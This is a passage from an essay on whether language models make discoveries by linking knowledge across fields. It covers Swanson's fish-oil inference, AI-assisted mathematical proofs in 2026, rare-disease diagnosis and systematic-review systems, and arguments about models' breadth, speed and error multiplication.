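Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, showed in 1986 that such connections exist. In people with Raynaud's syndrome, small blood vessels narrow too much in the cold, and the fingers and toes lose circulation. Raynaud's researchers had described several things that tended to be abnormal in these patients. Fish oil researchers, who rarely cited work on Raynaud's, had described how fish oil affects the same things.

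| | In people with Raynaud's | Effect of fish oil |
|---|---|---|
| Thickness of the blood | Often high | Lowers it |
| Clumping of platelets | Often high | Reduces it |
| Narrowing of small vessels | Excessive in the cold | Reduces it |

If some papers show that A affects B and others show that B matters in C, a reader who knows both can suggest that A affects C. Swanson inferred in this way that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. In a small controlled trial reported in 1989, fish oil delayed attacks in the cold for patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying cause, but not for those whose Raynaud's was caused by another disease.

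The inference produces only a hypothesis. Thick blood might be a result of the syndrome rather than a cause, or fish oil might change it too little to matter. If a disease has three such abnormalities, and 200 foods and drugs affect each one, the same reasoning produces up to 600 candidates, most of them useless, and the hard part is recognising which ones deserve a trial.

Swanson found a similar link between magnesium and migraine in 1988, and other researchers later wrote software to search for more. Four decades later, researchers still often use fish oil as their test case, which suggests that clear successes have been rare.

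### Why the models of 2023 had found nothing

The economist Tyler Cowen quipped in 2023 that the models probably had made such connections and "we just haven't asked them". He later wrote that this had become less clear. The quip is partly right, since few people ask a chatbot which food might treat which disease, but it implies that the models would have produced discoveries if asked.

The writer Gwern Branwen offered a different explanation in *LLM Daydreaming*. A model's weights are frozen in ordinary use, so it cannot learn from its failed attempts. Gwern knows of no one with comparable amnesia who produced a major new idea. A model also stops computing once it has answered, whereas people keep thinking in the background. Gwern suspects that the brain constantly retrieves pairs of memories, checks whether they combine into anything interesting, and makes a person aware of only the rare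 successes. The essay gives the example of a pun about buying kohl at the department store Kohl's, which might occur to someone thinking about something else.

Gwern suggests giving models a similar process. A program would draw two concepts at random and ask a model for a non-obvious link between them. A second model would score the idea for novelty, coherence and usefulness. The program would store the best ideas so that later rounds could combine them with others. The method depends on good ideas being easier to recognise than to produce.

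Gwern guesses that this kind of search could make a model up to 20 times as expensive to run. An exhaustive search would cost far more. When the GPTKB researchers extracted facts from GPT-4o-mini, it named 2.9 million people, places and things, and the number of pairs among them is about

(2.9 million)² / 2 ≈ 4.2 trillion.

If the model spent 1,000 tokens on each pair of subjects and wrote 100 tokens a second, one copy would need about 1.3 million years to cover every pair. A million copies could finish in 16 months, but someone would then have to pick out the good ideas. Doubling the number of subjects a model knows would quadruple the number of pairs, so the more subjects it knows, the better it needs to be at choosing which pairs to examine.

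Another reply is that people rarely make such connections either. Millions of people saw maps on which Africa and South America seem to fit together before anyone made a serious case that the continents had moved. Farmers bred animals selectively for thousands of years before Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace proposed natural selection. Both men credited an essay on population by Thomas Malthus, which by then had been in print for decades.

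These examples show that knowing both parts of an idea is usually not enough to come up with it. They do not fully answer Patel's argument, because the person he imagines has memorised far more than any naturalist or mapmaker. But nobody has a memory like that, so his assumption about what such a person would do is a guess.

### Old papers mistaken for new proofs

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists more than a thousand problems posed by Paul Erdős. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten that the site listed as open. Bloom objected that "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found the answers in existing papers, and the executive deleted the announcement.

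This was recall aided by a search engine, and the model had proved nothing new. It was still useful, because a paper may state a result in very different terms from the problem it solves, and the searcher has to recognise that the two match. Bloom's list already changed fairly often because someone had found an existing solution. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 problems moved from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, including some that mathematicians had solved years earlier.

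Models soon began to contribute new solutions, at first only to small problems. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes how Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, started browsing Bloom's list one evening that October. By the time the article appeared, language models had helped solve several minor but long-standing problems.

### Six months of proofs

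On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, the first famous problem solved by a model. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. *Mathslopapocalypse* (Grossman, 2026) reports that it withdrew three within a day and revised 14 more. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the manuscripts fully solved 63% of the problems and proved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. Each result took about three hours of computing on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same, OpenAI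 spent between $1,100 and $11,000 for each problem on which the model made progress.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. The hypothesis concerns where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude and released the proof as 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several checking programs the next day.

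Three days later Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI followed with its own. For almost fifty years, computer scientists had seen this problem as a stepping stone to the bigger problem of P versus NP, which asks whether answers that are easy to check are always easy to find (Herbst, 2026, *167 Years, Then a Week*). VP ≠ VNP compares two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Both combine the products ad and bc, and a 20-by-20 table has 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products. A shortcut gives the determinant in roughly 8,000 steps, a number that grows only as the cube of the table's width. The new proofs show that no shortcut of this general kind exists for the permanent.

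djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This matters because a computer might stumble on a counterexample by trying many possibilities, whereas a general proof usually needs an argument that covers every case.

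These results weaken Cowen's explanation, because mathematicians had been asking models about open problems for some time. Asking was necessary, but the model also had to be good enough to solve them. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Xiaolei Wu writes that he had tried "many times" to settle a well-known question about Thompson's group F with ChatGPT, without success, before OpenAI's release answered it.

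Gwern's explanation also needs revising. OpenAI's model solved these problems without a background process for daydreaming about random concepts, and Alpöge's proof came from weeks of directed work. A model with frozen weights and no idle thought can evidently make discoveries when someone supplies the problem and it can reason about it for hours.

Language models in 2023 most likely lacked the reasoning needed for new discoveries. GPT-4 already had broad knowledge, but it scored zero for reasoning about new problems in *A Definition of AGI*. In Li's tests, too, skill grew much faster than factual knowledge in models of a given size. Larger models have also learned more facts, but a modest increase in knowledge poorly explains how models went from no famous proofs to dozens in a few months.

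### How a method crossed into geometry

The change may have been better reasoning, but the model still needed knowledge to reason with. The unit-distance problem is the most detailed example of how broad knowledge contributed.

The problem asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with spacing 1, most points have four neighbours at that distance, which makes about 2n pairs. Erdős found that a finer grid does better. If the spacing is one fifth of a unit, the neighbours include the point five steps to the right, but also the point three steps across and four up, because 3² + 4² = 5². Each point now has 12 neighbours at distance 1, for about 6n pairs. Distances that arise in more ways give more pairs, but the number per point grows very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, so that the total would never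 exceed

n^(1 + a term that shrinks to zero).

OpenAI's model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ stays fixed as n grows. The improvement is tiny, with δ about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ in one simplified version of the proof.

The model reached this result using algebraic number theory. The points of a square grid correspond to numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with an endless sequence of richer number systems, which number theorists had known how to construct since the 1960s. It then projected the resulting points onto the plane.

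This is close to what Patel had in mind, since the tools were published and most people who worked on the geometry problem did not use them. But knowing both subjects was not enough. Will Sawin, a number theorist who studied the proof, explained why an expert might have given up. The natural idea is to choose one richer number system and take more and more of its points. That gives the same bound as Erdős's grid, so the choice of system seems to make no difference. The model instead limited the size of the points and kept making the number system more complex.

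According to Bloom, finding the argument would have required a mathematician to spend a long time on the problem, try seriously to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, think it worthwhile to explore other number systems, and know the relevant theory. If one capable mathematician in ten met each condition, independently of the others, only one in 10,000 would meet all four. The model's broad knowledge met the last condition. The others required time and a willingness to pursue ideas that looked unpromising.

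Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, suggested a way to describe this mixture. Suppose an expert could complete a proof after receiving hints that take k bits to write down, and would then need time t. Without the hints, the expert could try every possibility, so the difficulty is roughly

2ᵏ + t.

A solver who lacks 20 bits of hints has about a million possibilities to try, and one who lacks 60 bits has about 10¹⁸. Broad knowledge shortens the hints needed, because a hint to use a certain theorem is enough only for a solver who knows the theorem. Speed makes it practical to try more possibilities. Gowers thought the unit-distance proof needed fairly short hints, which would help explain why a model could find it.

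A later experiment supports the view that long reasoning mattered. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system that ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same problem without internet access. Over 15 rounds of exploration, the system carried its partial results, objections and failed attempts from each round to the next. Its 22-page draft reached the same central idea as OpenAI's proof. The team already knew that the conjecture was false, so this was an easier test than finding the first disproof. But the result suggests that a publicly available model had the required number theory in its weights and needed a long, organised search to use it.

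### Other borrowed methods

Roman Sauer, another contributor to the collection at Proofs and Prompts, found a similar case in OpenAI's October release. A favourite trick of his replaces a curved space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. He and Sabine Braun had used it in a paper about curvature. Both the trick and the paper appear in the model's solutions to two problems that, in Sauer's view, "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions "deeply creative". Sauer had already brought the method into geometry, so the model did not make the first connection, but it found two more places where the method would work.

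A person made some of the main connections in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for a different kind of number system. One of those proofs, by Sergei Stepanov, counts points using a function that is zero many times over at each of them. Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to being zero many times over. Alpöge says that he guided the work towards a simpler setting where two ideas could be combined, and that Claude then carried it much further with tools from the theory of automorphic forms. He writes that he has little mastery of the relevant part of that theory. Claude's breadth therefore let him pursue a strategy that he could not have finished with his own knowledge.

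The proof also took a great deal of work. Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October, so he and Claude needed about six weeks to produce an argument that takes 17 million lines to state in full. In March 2026, Terence Tao told Patel that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or "a new connection between two previously unconnected areas". Alpöge's description fits a new connection fairly well, but Williams notes that the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to judge how useful its ideas will be elsewhere.

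A superhuman memory may not have been necessary to find a proof. Mathematicians are also checking a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it is correct, a person with an ordinary memory found a proof at about the same time.

These cases may not be typical. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI published the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of its October proofs. For the rest, mathematicians have to infer from the finished papers where the ideas came from. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) says he thinks the papers contain clever new ideas that mathematicians could use in many ways once they understand them. This suggests that the model did more than combine known methods.

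One kind of breadth is easy to see in the October release, which covered most of the broad areas of mathematics. Wu found almost all the major open problems in his field, group theory, in one part of the release. A mathematician who solved even a few of these problems would be famous, and those few would almost certainly all be in one or two areas.

### Connections outside mathematics

The closest parallels to Swanson's work come from biology. In 2025 Google asked its AI co-scientist, a research system that ran on Gemini, how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had worked on the question for years but had not yet published their answer. The system's leading suggestion, that the DNA borrows tails from different viruses, matched what they had found. Penadés said afterwards that the pieces of the answer had all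 been published separately and the system had put them together. However, the system had access to a 2023 paper by his group that came close to the answer, so the remaining step was shorter than it first appeared.

The same year, the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse reported that its Robin system had proposed ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, as a treatment for dry macular degeneration, which damages a different part of the eye than glaucoma does. Scientists then tested the drug on retinal cells and found that it helped the cells clear debris, as Robin had predicted. Like the fish oil hypothesis, Robin's proposal linked a substance to a disease through a biological process. The cell experiment went further than Swanson had, but it did not show that the drug helps patients.

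Neither result is as impressive as proving the Riemann hypothesis, but this may be because medical discoveries take longer to confirm, and may have little to do with how well models reason about biology. A program can check in hours or days whether a proof settles a mathematical question, while a proposed medical connection has to be tested in experiments, and a clinical trial can take years. Models could therefore have made valuable medical connections that nobody has confirmed. The growing backlogs of untested hypotheses in the survey by Codreanu and colleagues fit this explanation.

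### Problems that nobody has posed

Patel's assumption about models is now false, at least in mathematics, where models have made new connections. Some of these led to discoveries that experts had failed to make for decades. The same results support his other assumption, that published knowledge contained many undiscovered connections. If a model can make progress on 372 open problems in about three hours each, existing methods must have been enough to reach a large share of the necessary ideas.

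His assumption about people now looks weaker. The models of 2023 had the memory he described and discovered almost nothing with it, which suggests that a moderately intelligent person with the same memory might not have discovered much either. Broad knowledge began to lead to discoveries once models could also reason well and had enough time to follow up unlikely ideas.

Patel's question is still partly open. He imagined a person who would notice a cure without being asked about that disease. In the mathematical cases, people had chosen the problems, often generations earlier, and being on a list of open problems was itself a sign that an answer would matter. Nicholas Williams, writing at Proofs and Prompts, points out that mathematicians also have to come up with good conjectures. Lean can check whether a theorem follows, but not whether it matters, so a model that looks for its own problems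 would need another way to tell a deep connection from wordplay.

Researchers could test this with Swanson's example by training a capable model only on text published before 1986, asking it, without mentioning Raynaud's, which treatments deserved a trial, and seeing where fish oil ranked. A rank of 5th would be evidence that the model can notice what matters, but if fish oil came 50,000th, the model would have stated the connection without discovering it in any useful sense.

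## The argument that breadth and speed are capabilities in their own right

A model does not have to discover anything to do work that no person can do. A hospital may need a diagnosis for a patient whose symptoms fall under four specialties, or a health ministry may want the findings of 10,000 papers by next week. Somebody could do each step, but nobody could do the whole job alone. This suggests a positive argument for calling models superhuman:

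1. A capability is a set of tasks that a system can complete to a stated standard.
2. Some tasks require more fields or languages than one person can master, or more hours than one person has.
3. No single person can complete those tasks to the standard.
4. Language models can complete some of them.
5. So language models are superhuman at those tasks.

The conclusion follows if "superhuman" means better than any individual, not better than any team. The conclusion is also modest, because the list of tasks might be short. The first premise implies that a crane is superhuman at lifting, which seems acceptable. The argument is interesting because these tasks are mental work that employers now pay professionals to do. Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise.

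Some broad tasks are easy to divide among specialists. Twenty-four translators can work separately to put a leaflet into 24 languages, so a model that does it alone mainly saves money. Other tasks require a single person or model to combine knowledge from several fields. A patient might see a kidney doctor about blood in the urine and an ear doctor about hearing loss, but together these symptoms suggest Alport syndrome, a genetic disorder that affects both the kidneys and the ears. If each doctor sees only one of the symptoms, both may miss the diagnosis.

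### Diseases that most doctors never see

*Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases* (Nguyen, Gray and colleagues, 2026) reports that rare diseases affect an estimated 446 million people, who wait an average of five years for a diagnosis. Most doctors will never see most of these diseases, so experience in one specialty is little help.

The team built a system called liteOdyssey by writing down how experts diagnose such patients. GPT-5.4 followed the written procedure on 50 practice cases, a second model looked for the step where each failure began, and clinicians decided which corrections to accept. In the final version, the model has to start from the patient's most specific symptoms, list candidate genes, build a case for and against each disease, and then compare its leading diagnosis with rarer diseases that might fit better.

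On 1,243 public test cases covering 722 diseases, liteOdyssey ranked the right disease first 59.3% of the time, compared with 26.5% for GPT-5.4 from its weights alone. The table shows how often the right disease came first as the parts of the system were added one at a time, using a slightly stricter marking rule.

| What GPT-5.4 had | 370 cases from one standard set | 150 cases of poorly indexed diseases |
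|---|---|---|
| The patient's symptoms | 34.3% | 6.0% |
| A better prompt as well | 36.8% | 4.7% |
| Medical databases as well | 44.9% | 30.7% |
| The full procedure as well | 55.9% | 60.7% |

Memorised facts helped little with the poorly indexed diseases. The databases and the experts' procedure accounted for nearly all of the performance, and a much smaller model using both came within 2.4 points of GPT-5.4 on the larger test set. The useful breadth here was the ability to read evidence from any branch of medicine and follow instructions about how to weigh it.

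The results were much worse for real patients whom ordinary doctors had failed to diagnose. The 515 cases tested had all eventually been solved by the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a group of American hospitals that takes such patients. An adapted liteOdyssey, running on GPT-5.3, ranked the right disease first in 20.4% of cases, compared with 16.7% for the model alone. Physicians who reviewed a sample without knowing which system had written each answer judged that liteOdyssey gave the exact diagnosis for 31.8% of patients and the model alone for 26.6%.

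Nguyen and colleagues attribute the lower scores to harder cases. Another possible reason is that the public cases come from published case reports, which liteOdyssey may sometimes have found when it searched the medical literature.

The team included only patients whom their first doctors had failed to diagnose and the network had diagnosed, so on this sample the first doctors would score zero and the network 100%. The model scored between the two, but much closer to the first doctors. That is useful to a patient who cannot get into the network, but it is some way from superhuman.

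Individual doctors are easier to outperform. *A phenotype-based AI pipeline outperforms human experts in differentially diagnosing rare diseases* compared 50 physicians with PhenoBrain, a program designed for rare diseases, on cases from five hospital departments.

| | Right disease first | Right disease in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 40.7% | 48.1% |
| Physicians with outside assistance | 44.7% | 52.4% |
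| PhenoBrain | 49.3% | 81.3% |

PhenoBrain's lead over the physicians could be chance on the first guess, but it is too large for that in the top ten. The physicians gained only about seven points from having ten guesses instead of one, which suggests that they ran out of diseases to consider. That small gain is close to a direct measurement of a limit on human breadth. However, the program that exceeded that limit was a specialised one, and the version of ChatGPT in the same test put the right disease first only 24.0% of the time.

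Breadth also requires a model to do reasonably well in every specialty, and an average score can hide a weak one. *Hx2Dx* (2026) tested seven models on 1,000 difficult cases that they had to investigate through conversation. GLM 5.3 Flash was at least partly right in more than 42% of cases in every specialty with enough cases to measure. Three weaker models fell below 20% in most specialties, and in dermatology two of the seven models each got one case out of 17 and another got none. A patient who consulted one of those models about a rash would have no way of knowing that it did badly in dermatology.

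Diagnosis is also only part of a doctor's job. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark for second opinions that draw on several specialties, cites earlier work on 2,400 real cases in which good diagnostic accuracy did not guarantee good decisions about tests and treatment.

### Reviews that take a year

The evidence is stronger for tasks where the main obstacle is time, such as systematic reviews, which try to find every study on a question and combine the results. Reviewers screen thousands of titles, read the papers that remain, and copy the important details into a table. Two people usually do each step separately to catch each other's mistakes.

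*Automation of systematic reviews with large language models* (Cao, 2025) compares a system called otto-SR with pairs of human reviewers. Otto-SR kept 96.7% of the relevant papers, compared with 81.7% for the humans, and both rejected about 98% of the irrelevant ones. It was also better at extracting details from the papers (93.1% accuracy against 79.7%). It then reproduced and updated 12 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation known for careful medical reviews, in two days. Cao estimates that the same work would take one person about 12 years.

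*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, a conference abstract on the project, calls this "superhuman performance". The system found 114 eligible studies while the original reviewers found 64, although some of the extra studies may be newer than the original reviews. The additional data made the results of two reviews statistically significant and those of a third no longer significant, so the difference could matter to patients. The comparison with 12 years of work is less convincing, because otto-SR was designed to automate screening and extraction. People still have to choose a question worth reviewing and decide what the answer means for treatment.

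*Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) gives a more cautious estimate. For an average disease-causing organism, its system took 20 hours to screen 9,132 articles and extract data from 395 of them. The paper estimates that people would need 385 hours, or 48 working days, but warns against treating the difference as evidence that the system can replace experts.

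One person could do 385 hours of work in about ten weeks, so speed makes a new task possible only when the work is needed sooner than that. If a ministry needs the review within a week of an outbreak, the model can deliver it and no individual can. If the ministry can wait until next spring, the model is only a cheaper way to get the same review.

### Teams already do this work

Nobody expects one person to carry out a large review or solve every rare disease case. Hospitals hold meetings of specialists, and the United Nations employs translators for each of its official languages. A critic can therefore accept the whole argument and reply that outperforming any individual at a team's job is not much of an achievement.

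Defenders usually answer by pointing to the drawbacks of using a team. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) describes a human review of 536 papers on COVID-19 that took about a year, even with specialised software. Although the reviewers had trained together, two people reading the same paper agreed on only 74% of the details on average. *LUMEN* (2026), a system that automates the whole process, costs $19 to $29 per review. Its developers describe the output as a starting point for researchers, not a finished analysis.

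Specialists also have to work out which other specialists to consult. Sixteen specialties make 120 possible pairs, and a kidney doctor who doesn't suspect an ear disease has no reason to call an ear doctor. A model doesn't need this step, because it was trained on text about both fields.

These replies show that models are often faster and cheaper than teams, but not that they do better work. On the Undiagnosed Diseases Network's patients, the team did far better. Cost still matters, because most patients with an unexplained illness will never have experts from several hospitals study their case. For them, the realistic alternative to a model is a busy doctor.

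### Why a merely human-level system may never exist

A more ambitious argument concludes from the same advantages that there would never be a general system only as good as a person. A system with the general ability of an ordinary professional would already read faster than any person, know more subjects and run in as many copies as its owner could afford, so it would surpass every individual as soon as it matched one in general ability.

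Bostrom made this case in *Superintelligence*. He listed the advantages digital minds would have over brains, including faster components, larger memories, exact copying and the ability to share what each copy learns. He also compared progress in AI to a train that is likely to pass straight through "Humanville Station".

Dario Amodei put numbers on this argument in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). In a passage reproduced by the blog Brothers Judd, he writes that the computers used to train a powerful model could later run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies could work separately or together, like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". His later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeats the estimate and the qualification that slow software and the physical world may hold the copies back. Fortune (2026) reports that this essay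 compares the copies to 50 million Nobel Prize winners.

The large number of copies follows from how developers train models. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as writing does, because it also involves calculating how to change each weight. Reflection trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens in just under four weeks. In the same time, the same processors could in principle write three times as many, or about 71 trillion. One copy that writes 100 tokens a second produces about 240 million tokens in four weeks, so the processors could run nearly 300,000 copies. The true figure would be lower, since writing uses processors less efficiently than training does. But any company with enough processors to train a large model can also use them to run a large number of copies on the day training finishes.

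Amodei's version assumes more than Bostrom's, because he stipulates that the model is already smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Fifty million copies of such a model would obviously be superhuman. It is harder to say whether the same advantages would make a worker of ordinary ability superhuman.

Chess is a reason to doubt that speed gives a program an extra advantage once it matches people. Chess programs calculated much faster than people from the beginning, yet it took 30 years to get from a program's first tournament win against a person, in 1967, to Deep Blue's defeat of the world champion in 1997. How well the programs played already depended on their speed, so speed gave them no extra advantage when they reached the level of a good amateur. The same may be true of some language model skills. If a model needs its huge memory to match a lawyer at all, that memory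 is not an additional reason to expect the model to surpass the lawyer.

The threshold argument also treats general ability as arriving all at once, but current models have gained their skills at very different times. In *A Definition of AGI*, GPT-5 scored nine out of ten for general knowledge and zero for storing new long-term memories. This uneven progress supports the conclusion that no merely human-level system will exist, because when a model's weakest skill reaches the human level, most of its others will be far above it. But it undermines the idea of a sudden jump. Models can spend years being superhuman at some tasks and worse than a trainee at others, and they seem to be doing so now.

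### Whether the advantages multiply errors too

Speed and copies multiply whatever a model does, including its mistakes. Suppose that a correct piece of work is worth v, a wrong one costs c, and the model is right a share p of the time. The average value of each piece is

pv − (1 − p)c,

which is positive only if p is greater than c / (v + c). If a correct letter to a client is worth $100 and a wrong one costs $900, the model has to be right more than 90% of the time. At 95%, each letter is worth $50 on average. At 85%, each one loses $50, and a model that writes a hundred times as many letters loses a hundred times as much.

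A person who writes bad letters has the same problem, but writes fewer of them before someone notices. Different people also tend to make different mistakes, so a second person often catches the first one's error, whereas copies of one model are much more likely to make the same mistake.

Running extra copies of a model helps most when someone can recognise a right answer. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten will succeed. Mathematics comes close to this ideal because a proof checker can reject failed attempts. Diagnosing rare diseases is an intermediate case, since a genetic test can often confirm or rule out a suggested diagnosis, but each test costs money and the patient may have to wait.

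Without a good check, adding copies can make the results worse. *LUMEN* found that using several agents was essential for extracting data but harmful for screening papers. This can happen, for example, when any screener can reject a paper alone. If three screeners must all approve a paper, and each independently rejects 5% of the relevant ones, the review loses about 14% of them.

Large volumes also create work for other people. In tests, otto-SR wrongly kept 2.1% of irrelevant papers. At that rate, it would wrongly keep about 3,000 of the 146,276 references in the Cochrane project. Pairs of human screeners would have kept nearly as many, but over years instead of two days. Academics made a similar complaint about OpenAI's mathematics papers, likening their arrival to a "giant bomb", according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman defends OpenAI’s science blitz*.

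Breadth and speed multiply a model's competence where the model is already accurate enough, as otto-SR was at screening and extraction, or where its work is easy to check. In other work, such as advising a client or treating a patient without supervision, a faster model with the same error rate may only do more harm.

### Altman's claim about top scientists

Some AI executives now talk as if models have surpassed the most capable people. On 2 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told an energy conference in Abu Dhabi that at the start of the year AI "was mostly not as smart as our smartest scientist", and that "now it's mostly smarter than them" (The Express Tribune, *AI models mostly smarter than top scientists, OpenAI's Altman says*, 2026).

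The word "mostly" makes Altman's claim ambiguous. He may have meant that AI beats the best scientists at most things, or that it beats most of the best scientists. The Turkish news agency Anadolu reported him as saying that AI is smarter than most scientists, in *OpenAI CEO'su Altman yapay zekanın şu an çoğu bilim insanından zeki olduğunu*. This third reading is a much weaker claim, since most scientists are not among the smartest.

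Altman also had a commercial interest. At the same event, OpenAI announced partnerships with the Emirati technology group G42 and with Adnoc, Abu Dhabi's state oil company. *Adnoc signs agreement with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI* (Gnana, 2026) reports that Adnoc will be the first energy company to adopt OpenAI's Frontier AI. A month later, Altman went further and said that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026).

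A commercial interest does not make the claim false. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Crows That AI Is Now Smarter Than the Brightest Human*, scorns the claim and recalls that people mocked OpenAI for saying that GPT-5 had the intelligence of someone with a PhD, but concedes that this earlier boast "sort of" came true in 2026.

Public Knowledge Project's *Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology*, a commentary that predates Altman's speech, took the opposite view. It accepted that AI was faster than people in some domains, but said that "significant obstacles" remained, including outperforming top humans across most domains and coordinating many copies. The year's proofs have weakened the first objection, at least for mathematics.

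Chandra and colleagues are better placed to judge. GPT-6 Astra solved almost all of their unpublished physics problems, which supports Altman if "smarter" means better at difficult calculations that someone else has set up. But in the researchers' experience, models are still poor at judging when to switch to a better problem. Top scientists owe much of their reputation to that kind of judgement, and Altman's comparison leaves it out.
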